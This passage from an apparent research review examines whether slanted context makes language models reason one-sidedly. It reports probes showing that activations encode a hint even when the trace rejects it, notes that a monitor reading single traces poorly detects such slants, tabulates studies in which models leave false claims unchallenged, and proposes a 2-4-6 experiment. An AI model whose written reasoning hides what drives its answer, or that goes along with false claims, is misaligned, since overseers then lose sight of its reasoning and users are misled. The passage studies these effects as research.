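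Another probe used the model's activations to predict which option the hint had named. For Qwen on a general-knowledge test with the expert hint, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the trace, fell in the middle to near the 25% expected from guessing, and rose to 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But accuracy was also high when the model had rejected the hint, so the activations can encode a hint that did not decide the answer.

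Reading a single trace is thus an unreliable way to find a slant, though a more capable monitor than GPT-5-nano might do better. A reader can spot an invented fact or a doubt that the model dismissed, but can't tell what the model would have written in another context, or which facts it could have used and didn't. Comparing traces for the same question after different texts shows how the model's reasoning changes with context. Supplying a fixed set of evidence, such as the twelve shop records, lets the reader count what the model ignored.

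### Existing biases and biases from the context

Only a comparison between contexts can show that the water article made a model reason one-sidedly. The studies above differ in whether they made such a comparison and in what they changed.

| Study | Slant without slanted context | Effect of changing the context | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jhaveri and colleagues | Models mostly test sets that fit their guess | More falsifying tests, mainly in models with a trace | Advice, or the wording of the goal |
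| Sathyanathan and colleagues | 15–21% of false claims unchallenged | 37–70% unchallenged | A presumed claim and a request to support it |
| Wan and colleagues | Reasoning tends to follow the first answer | Models often resist another model's reasoning | The source and conclusion of the reasoning |
| He and colleagues | Beliefs tend to move further in the direction they started | The tendency remains widespread | Advice to keep or challenge the first view |
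| Sadhu and colleagues | Most models miss many defeating updates | A larger gap in five of six models | The order of two questions |
| Mirtaheri and Belkin | Not measured | Some answers switch to the hinted option | A hint naming an answer |

The second column describes biases that models already have, which are large enough that an experimenter could mistake them for transfer. The changes in the third column depend on the context, but the contexts differed in their instructions, claims, hints or question order. None of these experiments compared a careful argument with a self-sealing one for the same claim. In the closest comparison elsewhere, a user displayed a particular bias, and the model showed no general tendency to develop the same one.

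The 2-4-6 task could replace the bus lane question in such an experiment. A model would read the balanced or the self-sealing article about the water and then look for a hidden rule about numbers. Officials have no stake in these numbers, so a belief that figures are often faked would hardly explain a change in the model's behaviour. The experimenter could count the proposals that don't fit the model's current guess, and how often the model repeats a guess that the last answer refuted. The second count comes close to measuring immunity to evidence, without needing a model to judge whether a dismissal was reasonable.

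The best model to test would depend on the task. Qwen3-32B with a trace already makes so few falsifying proposals that a self-sealing article could hardly reduce them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a ratio of 0.66, leaves more room for a fall. For the DERELAB puzzles, however, Qwen3-32B with extended thinking would be a good choice, because it handles 87% of defeating updates correctly and its accuracy could fall a long way.
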